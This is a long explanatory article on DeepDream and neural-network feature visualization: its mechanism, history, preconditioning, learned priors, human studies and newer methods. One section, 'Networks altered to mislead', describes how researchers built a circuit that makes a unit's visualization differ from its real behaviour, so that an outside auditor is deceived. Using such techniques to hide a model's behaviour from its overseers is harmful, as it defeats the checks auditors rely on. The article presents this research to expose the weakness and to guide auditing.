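In a real network, the steps change pixels that units share. Suppose brightening one pixel raises the first activation and lowers the second by the same amount. The two units then contribute +3 and −1 to the pixel's change, so it gets brighter and the second unit's response falls. A weak response can therefore disappear if it conflicts with a strong one. The changes can also activate a unit that was inactive at first, and DeepDream then strengthens that unit's response too.

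### Why dogs appear in clouds

The same feedback explains the most famous pictures. If part of a cloud looks slightly like a bird, some units that respond to bird-like shapes are weakly active. A step makes the cloud a little more bird-like, those units respond more strongly, and the next step increases their activity even more. Mordvintsev and colleagues compare this to children finding shapes in clouds.

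The imagery DeepDream adds depends first on the photograph. In the post's examples, horizons filled with towers and pagodas, rocks and trees turned into buildings, and birds and insects appeared among leaves. The choice of layer also matters. Lower layers add strokes and simple ornaments, while higher ones add complex features or whole objects.

The dogs come mainly from the training data. Mordvintsev told Bailey (2019), in *DeepDream Creator Unveils Very First Images After Three Years*, that ImageNet has about 120 categories of dog breeds and that a network needs many features to tell them apart. With so many units responding to parts of dogs, a random patch of cloud is fairly likely to excite one. The best evidence is that the same algorithm produces different images when the training data changes. Networks trained on Places, a collection of scenes from MIT, produced architecture and landscapes.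 The artist Mario Klingemann told Bailey that a network he had trained on album covers, with a "skull" category, tended to turn any face into a skull.

One early test image showed a kitten and a beagle. The historian of science Miller writes in *DeepDream* that Mordvintsev fed in only the part with the kitten. The result was a beast with dog-like features, two sets of eyes on its head and another on its haunches, and a few spiders in the background. The code never uses the class scores, so this doesn't mean that GoogLeNet would have classified the kitten as a dog. After 40 steps, a patch that barely activated a dog-related unit can look like a complete dog, so the picture shows which features could be amplified but gives little idea of how strongly each responded to the original photograph. Mordvintsev and colleagues claimed only that the technique gives a "qualitative sense" of how abstract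 a layer's features are.

The photograph's influence can also vanish. In the notebook's last experiment, the program runs all 40 steps, zooms in by 5%, feeds the result back in and repeats this 100 times. Each zoom keeps the central 95% of the width, so after 99 zooms only about 0.6% of the original width remains in view, or roughly six pixels of the 1,024-pixel-wide sample photograph of a sky. Practically everything visible by then comes from the network. According to the notebook, some patterns keep coming back in these sequences, as if many starting points led to the same few places. Starting from noise has a similar effect, and the post includes "dreams" that the team made this way with a network trained on Places.

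### Caricaturization and guide images

In late 2015, Mahendran and Vedaldi described a close relative of DeepDream, which they called caricaturization and said was inspired by the Google post. It also starts from a photograph $x_0$ and exaggerates the patterns that a layer detects in it. If $\Phi(x)$ stands for the layer's activations for image $x$, the quantity to maximize, apart from the image priors, is

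$$\frac{\langle \Phi(x), \Phi_0 \rangle}{\|\Phi_0\|^2}, \qquad \Phi_0 = \max(0, \Phi(x_0))$$

The angle brackets mean multiplying each current activation by the matching entry of $\Phi_0$ and adding up the products. The entries of $\Phi_0$ are the activations for the original photograph, with negative values set to zero, and stay fixed throughout. DeepDream uses the current activations in place of $\Phi_0$, and these change at every step.

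Suppose the activations of the three-unit layer start at (3, 1, 0) and later become (4, 1, 2) because the changed pixels have switched on the third unit. The table gives the push on each unit under each method, leaving out priors and overall scale. The last row is for Mahendran and Vedaldi's 2014 inversion method, which aims to match the original activations.

| Method | Push at (3, 1, 0) | Push at (4, 1, 2) |
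|---|---|---|
| Maximizing the second unit | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 0) |
| DeepDream | (3, 1, 0) | (4, 1, 2) |
| Caricaturization | (3, 1, 0) | (3, 1, 0) |
| Inversion | (0, 0, 0) | (−1, 0, −2) |

DeepDream and caricaturization first change the picture in the same direction, but DeepDream then also amplifies the third unit, which did not respond to the photograph at all, while caricaturization ignores it. Even so, caricaturization can add objects to the picture. Mahendran and Vedaldi tested it on a photograph of a red fox with a network called VGG-M. They found that caricaturizing the first layers only saturated the colours, while caricaturizing the fifth convolutional layer emphasized the head. Caricaturizing the fully connected layers, whose units are not tied to a position in the image, added several fox heads to the background.

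Mahendran and Vedaldi trace the first version of caricaturization to the saliency maps of Simonyan and colleagues. The similarity is limited, since a saliency map concerns one chosen class and does not change the photograph, whereas DeepDream changes the photograph over many steps to amplify what a whole layer detects.

A later version of the notebook lets the user steer the process with a second picture, the guide. At each position in the layer, the code takes the dot product of the current activations with those at every position in the guide, then uses the guide activations that give the largest result as the push. If the current activations are again (3, 1, 0) and the guide has two positions, (1, 4, 0) and (2, 0, 1), the dot products are 7 and 6, so the code picks (1, 4, 0). The second unit gets four times the push of the first, whereas the ordinary objective would have given it a third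 as much as the first. Using a picture of flowers as the guide changed the style of the image without any new training.

### How Mordvintsev arrived at the method

Mordvintsev had worked in computer vision before he joined Google in Zurich, where he was assigned to SafeSearch, a team that keeps spam and pornography out of search results. DeepDream was a side project. According to Miller, he wanted to know why convolutional networks worked at all and what happened in their hidden layers, which he called "transparent but very, very obscure".

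Mordvintsev came to the method through existing work on visualization. Just before DeepDream, he made pictures for all 1,000 ImageNet classes using AlexNet and an algorithm inspired by a published paper, according to *The Art and Science of Alexander Mordvintsev*, an article by Kate Vass Galerie, which sells his prints. He then improved the image quality step by step, and only at the end switched to amplifying what the network already detected in a given picture.

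By Mordvintsev's account, the breakthrough came on the night of May 18, 2015. He told Bailey that he woke from a nightmare and, at two in the morning, tried an experiment he had been considering "for quite a while". He was attempting super-resolution, which means adding plausible detail to an image to make it sharper. The network added details, "but not the ones I expected". Miller writes that he woke just after midnight, afraid that there was an intruder, and sat up until two writing a report full of images for his colleagues. One of the early DeepDream images that Bailey reproduces is dated May 16. If that date is right, some of the work came before that night, which would fit the gallery's description of gradual progress.

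DeepDream keeps the connections in the network fixed and changes the image, as Williams had done in 1986 and Erhan and colleagues in 2009. Miller also describes this as Mordvintsev's "great idea" and wrongly says that an Oxford team adjusted the connections instead. Miller's description of the team's work fits the inversion method of Mahendran and Vedaldi, who were at Oxford, and they too kept the network fixed. The two methods differ in whether they have a target (last row of the table above). Inversion stops when the activations match its target, while DeepDream has none and keeps making the responses stronger.

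Mordvintsev made a more modest claim, saying, "There were many suggestions about understanding neural networks. Mine was very practical." More than three years later, he told Bailey in an interview that he still could not claim to understand how the networks worked.

### What the open code changed

On June 24, 2015, a week before Google released its code, the blogger 317070 (2015), in *Art*, presented an interactive visualization that he and his colleagues had built after reading the Google post. Their own code, published on July 2, included blurring between steps and a statistical prior on small patches of the image at several scales. The post had therefore been enough for specialists to build something similar, but they had to choose their own ways of suppressing noise.

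Google's notebook specified the details and let many more people experiment. They could change the photograph, the layer, the number of steps or the whole network, and the notebook encouraged them to write new objectives. One month after the original post, *Deepdream/Inceptionism* (Tyka, 2015) listed systematic explorations of individual layers, side-by-side comparisons of networks, visualizations of single classes, and networks trained on new data. Tyka considered new training data the best way to get more out of DeepDream. Because Caffe was hard to install, several websites had also appeared that processed uploaded pictures. DeepDream later became a standard programming exercise, with versions in the Keras examples and TensorFlow's tutorials. Some people told Mordvintsev that it had brought them into machine learning.

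Artists used the code to make images that weren't dominated by dogs. Klingemann switched off selected activations, which he called "neural lobotomy", and Kogan (2015), in *Deepdream prototypes*, made animations by zooming into the output while alternating between layers. Bailey thought overuse had made the style kitsch. Mordvintsev disagreed and told him that the same network could still produce "a beautiful universe of patterns" if people were more selective about what they amplified.

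## Mordvintsev's later feature visualization and tests of what it shows

To be more selective about what to amplify, Mordvintsev went back to single channels in his 2016 notebook *DeepDreaming with TensorFlow*, which a GitHub user, izgzhen (2018), later reposted. In 2017, he, Olah and Schubert developed the notebook's main idea further in *Feature Visualization*, and researchers still use the method from that article. Experiments have since tested how much people can learn about a network from the resulting images.

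### Normalizing the gradient by frequency

The notebook starts from a grey image with a little noise and maximizes the average activation of one GoogLeNet channel. Plain gradient ascent gave a rough pattern. Running it at several image sizes, as DeepDream does, improved the pattern, but the images were still mostly fine detail. Mordvintsev considered adding a smoothness prior, which would in effect blur the image a little at every step so that coarser patterns could become as strong as the fine detail. That would take more steps, so he strengthened the coarse part of the gradient instead.

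The code blurs the gradient, shrinks it to half size, enlarges it again and subtracts the result from the original, which leaves only the finest detail. It then does the same to the half-size version, and so on, four times in all, producing a Laplacian pyramid with five bands from fine to coarse. The code divides each band by its root mean square, so that all five have the same strength, and adds them back together.

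For example, suppose a row of four pixels has the gradient (5, −3, 3, −5), and averages of neighbouring pairs replace the blur. The coarse band is then (1, 1, −1, −1), which would make the left half brighter than the right. The fine band is what remains, (4, −4, 4, −4), a flicker four times as strong. Normalization gives the two bands equal strength, and they add up to (2, 0, 0, −2). With the bands normalized, ten steps at each of three sizes gave a smooth image within seconds on a graphics processor.

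### Preconditioning

In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert explained why changing the gradient in this way works. They described it as preconditioning, which means rescaling the directions in which an optimizer moves while leaving the objective alone. They also replaced the pyramid with a simpler scheme. Any image is a sum of waves, from broad gradations to pixel-to-pixel flicker, and the Fourier transform computes the strength of each. The optimizer adjusts a set of numbers $z$, one for each wave, and the image is

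$$x = \mathcal{F}^{-1}(w \odot z)$$

where $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ turns waves back into pixels and $w$ multiplies each wave by a fixed weight. The weights are larger for coarse waves, which are much stronger than fine ones in photographs.

If $g$ is the gradient for one wave in the image, the gradient for the corresponding entry of $z$ is $wg$. A step of size $\epsilon$ therefore changes the entry by $\epsilon w g$ and the image by $\epsilon w^2 g$. Suppose a coarse wave has gradient 1 and weight 10, and a fine wave has gradient 5 and weight 1. Ordinary gradient ascent moves the fine wave five times as far as the coarse one, but in the new coordinates the coarse wave moves 20 times as far as the fine one. (The 2017 images were made with Adam, an optimizer that also adapts the step for each coordinate, so the actual ratios differ.)

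Colours need similar treatment because the red, green and blue values of a photograph tend to rise and fall together. Olah and his colleagues measured these correlations in the training set and ran the optimization in colour coordinates that remove them.

A prior changes which images count as good solutions. For example, blurring the image at every step removes fine detail even if that detail strongly activates the unit. Preconditioning doesn't change any image's score. It makes fine detail grow more slowly, but the detail still accumulates if the gradient keeps pointing towards it.

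The distinction is less clear in practice, because the activation has many local peaks. If one peak lies in a coarse direction from the starting image and another in a fine direction, rescaling can determine which one the search climbs, even though it doesn't change their heights. Olah and his colleagues weren't sure whether their preconditioner leads to different images or only speeds up the search. Ordinary gradient descent kept improving with exponentially more steps, which suggests that it was just slow. But with all other regularizers turned off, the preconditioner still seemed to reduce high-frequency patterns. They also noted that the methods are hard to compare fairly because each needs its own settings.

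Preconditioning worked less well on later networks. In *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) used the 2017 method to make ten images for each ImageNet class with a vision transformer. On average, the images had far more high-frequency energy than photographs, a problem the researchers did not see with older networks such as VGG. Their method, MACO, fixes the strength of every wave at its average in real photographs and optimizes only the phases, which determine where the waves' peaks and troughs fall. Unlike with preconditioning, more optimization steps therefore cannot add high-frequency energy.

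### Several images for one unit

Preconditioning makes an image cleaner, but one image, or several nearly identical images from repeated runs, can't show everything a unit responds to. The 2017 article therefore optimizes several images together and adds a diversity term that rewards differences between them.

To compare two images, the method uses the Gram matrix of a layer, an idea from style transfer. Its entries are

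$$G_{ij} = \sum_{p} a_i(p)\, a_j(p)$$

where $a_i(p)$ is the activation of channel $i$ at position $p$. An entry is large if two channels are active in the same places, wherever those places are, so the matrix describes textures more than layout. The diversity term is the negative cosine similarity of the matrices, summed over all pairs of images. Near-copies lower the total, and the optimizer can avoid this by exciting the unit in a different way.

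Unit 143 in layer mixed4a seems to detect the texture of fur, but its single optimized image could suggest that it detects the tops of dogs' heads, because the image contains eyes and edges that curve downwards. With the diversity term, some images have no eyes and one has edges that curve upwards, but all of them share the texture of fur. Photographs that activate the unit broadly support this reading, including one of a spoon whose colour and texture resemble dog fur.

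The diversity term can also mislead, because rewarding differences between images sometimes introduces unrelated details, such as eyes. Nor does it necessarily separate categories as a person would. For a unit that responds to balls, it produced several types of ball but didn't cleanly separate soccer balls from golf or tennis balls.

For unit 55 in layer mixed4e, the images showed cats, foxes and cars. No single concept covers all three, and Olah and colleagues concluded that neurons "are not necessarily the right semantic units" for understanding networks. They also visualized combinations of units. Adding a "black and white" unit to a "mosaic" unit produced a black-and-white mosaic. Random combinations also often looked meaningful, but less often than single units did. They admitted they had almost no idea how to choose good combinations.

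### Credit and the Lucid library

The 2017 article's closing note on who did what calls preconditioning probably the biggest technical contribution and credits Mordvintsev with the earlier discovery that normalizing gradient frequencies had a "radical effect". Olah reframed this as adaptive gradient descent in a different basis, and together they then tried out ways of parameterizing images. Mordvintsev also introduced the diversity term, which Olah refined, and wrote the code on which all the experiments were based. Olah drafted most of the text and explored how to interpolate between neurons, and Schubert made the appendix that shows every channel in GoogLeNet.

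The authors wrote this statement themselves, so it isn't independent evidence. The notebook does support the first claim, since it contains the normalization method and predates the article. But the article's own timeline credits Audun Øygard with blurring the gradient in 2015, so Mordvintsev was not the first to suppress high frequencies in it. Others had also already looked for several facets of a unit. Wei and colleagues had grouped a class's training images by their activations, and Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune had started the optimization from varied photographs. The new step was to get diversity from a term in the objective.

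The code became Lucid, a library that could make both feature visualizations and DeepDream images and came with notebooks that ran in a browser. Olah and Satyanarayan (2018) announced it in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* as "building off our work on DeepDream". The longer article of the same name used GoogLeNet for its demonstrations because the network's neurons "seem unusually semantically meaningful". Many of the best-known feature visualizations come from this one network, which is a reason for caution in generalizing from them.

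Lucid's repository is now archived, and Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, lists its last update as February 2023. The 2017 method is still used in other implementations. *Probing the Probes* (2025), for example, uses one to visualize directions that stand for concepts such as "boat" or "horse".

### Learned priors

In 2016, Nguyen and several colleagues had tried a much stronger remedy for noise, a learned prior. They used a generator, a network trained to turn a short list of numbers $z$ into a realistic picture $G(z)$. The search then runs over these numbers instead of the pixels:

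$$z^* = \arg\max_z \; a(G(z))$$

The gradient of the activation $a$ passes back through the classifier to the pixels and then through the generator to $z$. Every image during the optimization is an output of the generator, so the results look far more like photographs than those of the 2017 method.

The disadvantage is that two networks now shape the picture. If a unit responds only to dark circles, a generator trained on photographs might draw a complete car around the circle, because dark circles in its training data are often wheels. A viewer would then mistake the unit for a car detector. *Feature Visualization* describes a range from no regularization, which produces noise, to real photographs, which contain misleading correlations, and places learned priors near the photographs. Fel and colleagues go further and consider it impossible to separate the two networks' contributions.

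### Can people use the images to predict activations?

If an image shows what a unit detects, someone who has seen it should be able to predict how the unit responds to new pictures. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. Ten participants saw reference images for a GoogLeNet channel, some with very high and some with very low activation, then chose which of two new photographs activated the channel strongly. The reference images came either from the 2017 method or from ImageNet.

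Participants chose correctly 82% of the time with synthetic images and 92% with photographs. Without reference images, they were close to the 50% chance level. With photographs they were also more confident, and about 3.7 seconds faster when they answered correctly. In a second experiment with 23 people, the gap was wider, with 72% correct for synthetic images and 91% for photographs. Experts did no better than laypeople. It also made no significant difference whether the researchers picked channels with easily interpretable images or chose them at random.

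Photographs arguably had an unfair advantage, since participants had to make predictions about other photographs. Borowski and colleagues replied that people mainly want to understand how a network treats natural images. This is reasonable, but it leaves open whether synthetic images are better for predicting responses to unusual inputs. The two test photographs also came from opposite ends of the channel's activation range, which made the task about as easy as possible.

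Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert had also claimed that optimization separates what causes a unit to respond from what merely occurs alongside the cause. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues tested this in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021). They took a photograph that strongly activated a unit and made two copies, each with a square patch covering a different part. Participants had to say which copy activated the unit more. Someone who knows that a unit responds to a dog's eyes should be able to predict that covering the eyes reduces the response more than covering the tail.

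| Task | Synthetic images | Photographs | No reference images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the photograph that activates a channel (Borowski and colleagues, first experiment) | 82% | 92% | near 50% |
| Choose the patch that matters less (Zimmermann and colleagues) | 68% | 66–67% | 60% |

Zimmermann's group recruited 323 people online and also took the test themselves. The synthetic images helped a little, but no more than photographs, a mixture of both, or photographs blurred everywhere except at the most important patch. Even with no reference images, people were right 60% of the time. The experiment therefore does not support the claim that optimized images reveal causes better, at least for people looking at GoogLeNet.

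Fel and colleagues used the same kind of test on the output units of three networks, with 174 participants. People who saw images from the 2017 method did not do significantly better than people who saw none, while those who saw MACO images did better than both groups. The vision transformer was the hardest of the three networks to predict. So the 2017 method's poor results don't apply to every form of activation maximization, but they make it risky to assume that its successes on GoogLeNet carry over to other networks.

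### Networks altered to mislead

In *Don't trust your eyes* (2023), Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues asked whether someone could change a unit's visualization without changing how the unit responds to photographs. They added a six-unit circuit to GoogLeNet. The circuit's output, unit A, responds to feathers in photographs, but its visualization shows a donut.

The circuit contains an existing feather unit F, an existing donut unit D, and a classifier E that outputs 1 for a photograph and 0 for an image from the visualization process. With a large constant $k$, one can write it as

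$$B = \max(0,\, D - kE), \quad C = \max(0,\, F - k(1 - E)), \quad A = B + C$$

When $k$ is 1,000, a photograph of a feather with F = 9 and D = 0.5 has E = 1, which makes B 0 and C 9. Unit A therefore outputs 9, as F would. For the noise from which a visualization starts, E is 0, so C is 0 and B equals D. The gradient then comes only from the donut unit, and the search produces an image of a donut. Images look artificial at every stage of the search, which makes them easy to classify, and the classifier was right 99.49% of the time. When Geirhos and colleagues altered every unit in the last layer, the network's ImageNet accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

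A second method needs no classifier. Optimized images usually activate a unit far more than any photograph does, so Geirhos and colleagues added units that stay at zero until the activation exceeds the range that photographs produce. This made the visualizations of all 512 units in a ResNet-50 layer nearly identical without changing the network's accuracy. Both methods require control over the network, so they mainly matter to an outside auditor who receives a model from a company that wants to hide something about it.

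The researchers then looked for a similar split in an ordinary GoogLeNet. They made an image for each class and compared the activations it caused, layer by layer, with those caused by photographs. On their scale, 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class, and 0 is that between photographs of different classes. The class images scored around 0 in the first two thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third. In most layers, then, the activations from a "cat" image resembled those from a cat photograph about as little as the activations from an airplane photograph would.

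This is good evidence that the network processes such images unusually, but it doesn't show that the features in them are wrong. Photographs of different classes still share natural colours and lighting, which synthetic images lack, and that may explain part of the gap. The check also covered only class units, whose meaning is known in advance, not the hidden units that people most often want to visualize.

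Finally, Geirhos and colleagues proved that knowing where a function has its maximum and minimum guarantees almost nothing about its other values. For example, two functions of a number between 0 and 1 can both have their minimum of 0 at 0 and their maximum of 1 at 1, while one stays near 0 until just before the end and the other jumps almost to 1 right at the start. Their "visualizations" are identical, but at 0.5 one function is near 0 and the other near 1, so the safest guess is 0.5. They proved that for neural networks in general, no method of interpreting the visualization can guarantee a better prediction than this midpoint guess.

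The proof concerns the worst case, and trained networks are not arbitrary functions. The participants who scored 82% in Borowski's experiment got useful information from images like these. Geirhos and colleagues recommend feature visualization for exploring a network but not for confirming a hypothesis about it, and they advise combining it with photographs and other methods. They add that photographs aren't a complete safeguard, since people can manipulate a network's top-activating examples too.

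### Work from 2025 and 2026

Several newer methods no longer maximize activation. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) adjusts an image until its activations inside the network have the same distribution as those of real reference images. These are photographs of the class being visualized or, for a hidden unit, the image patches that activate it most.

VITAL sorts a channel's activations for the generated image and for the reference, then matches them by rank. If the activations at four positions are (0, 9, 8, 7) for the generated image and (0, 0, 1, 6) for the reference, the targets become (0, 6, 1, 0). The highest activation stays highest, but the other two strong activations must fall to 1 and 0. This discourages the repeated motifs that fill many optimized images. For hidden units, VITAL also weights each activation by its relevance to the unit, so that features such as grass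 behind an animal have less influence on the picture.

Görgün and colleagues used CLIP, a separate model of the same type as OpenCLIP, to classify each generated image. The table shows how often its top prediction was correct.

| Network visualized | 2017 method | MACO | VITAL | Real photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 6.7% | 12.9% | 66.6% | 69.1% |
| ConvNeXt | 2.8% | 7.2% | 63.5% | 65.7% |
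| ViT-L-16 | 1.7% | 3.9% | 68.2% | 64.8% |

The 2017 method's images were each made to maximize ResNet50's score for one class, but ResNet50 assigned only 21.3% of them to that class, compared with 99.9% of VITAL's images. In a study with 58 people, VITAL's images also got higher ratings, and participants who described them without hints came closer to the right class.

These are large improvements in recognizability. But VITAL copies statistics from photographs of the right class, so its images are recognizable partly because of which photographs were chosen. If every reference photograph of a dumbbell includes an arm, the image may include one even if the "dumbbell" unit ignores arms. The relevance weights should reduce this problem, but the main method doesn't use them for class units.

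Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, returned to learned priors with a diffusion model. Instead of one best image, they draw samples from

$$q(x) \propto p(x)\, e^{\beta s(x)}$$

where $p(x)$ is how likely the diffusion model considers an image, $s(x)$ is the activation, and $\beta$ sets how much the activation counts. Suppose 90% of images have activation 0 and 10% have activation 3. With $\beta = 1$, the second group makes up about 69% of the samples. Images that activate the feature become more common, but ordinary ones remain more likely than strange ones with the same activation. In practice, the method adds the gradient of the activation to each of the diffusion model's denoising steps.

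Zhou and colleagues also addressed the problem of units that respond to cats, foxes and cars by visualizing the features of a sparse autoencoder variant they trained. A sparse autoencoder is a network that re-expresses a layer's activations as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at once. Each feature tends to represent one concept. For 100 features of the vision model DINOv3, four people rated how clearly a set of images showed a shared concept, from 1 to 4, without knowing which method had made the images. The new method averaged 2.92 and MACO 1.92, with both tuned to similar activation levels.

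These ratings measure how clear a concept looks. Clarity is easier to achieve than a correct prediction of what activates the feature, and a strong prior can make a wrong explanation look clear. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their prior may favour natural-looking images and miss unnatural patterns that the model also responds to.

Sparse features don't always yield one stable picture either. In *Deep Dreams Are Made of This*, one feature of a diffusion model produced human figures at two of the denoising stages where it was most active, but plain images at a third.

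Researchers also still have to choose among several runs. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) describes gradient ascent on a model that predicts brain responses. Searches targeting a brain region known to respond to faces produced face-like images, but the clearest face did not have the highest activation. In 2009, Erhan and colleagues kept the highest-scoring of nine runs, whereas the 2026 paper recommends looking at all the runs and choosing by eye. Choosing by eye may give a more recognizable picture, but it also lets the researcher's expectations influence the choice.
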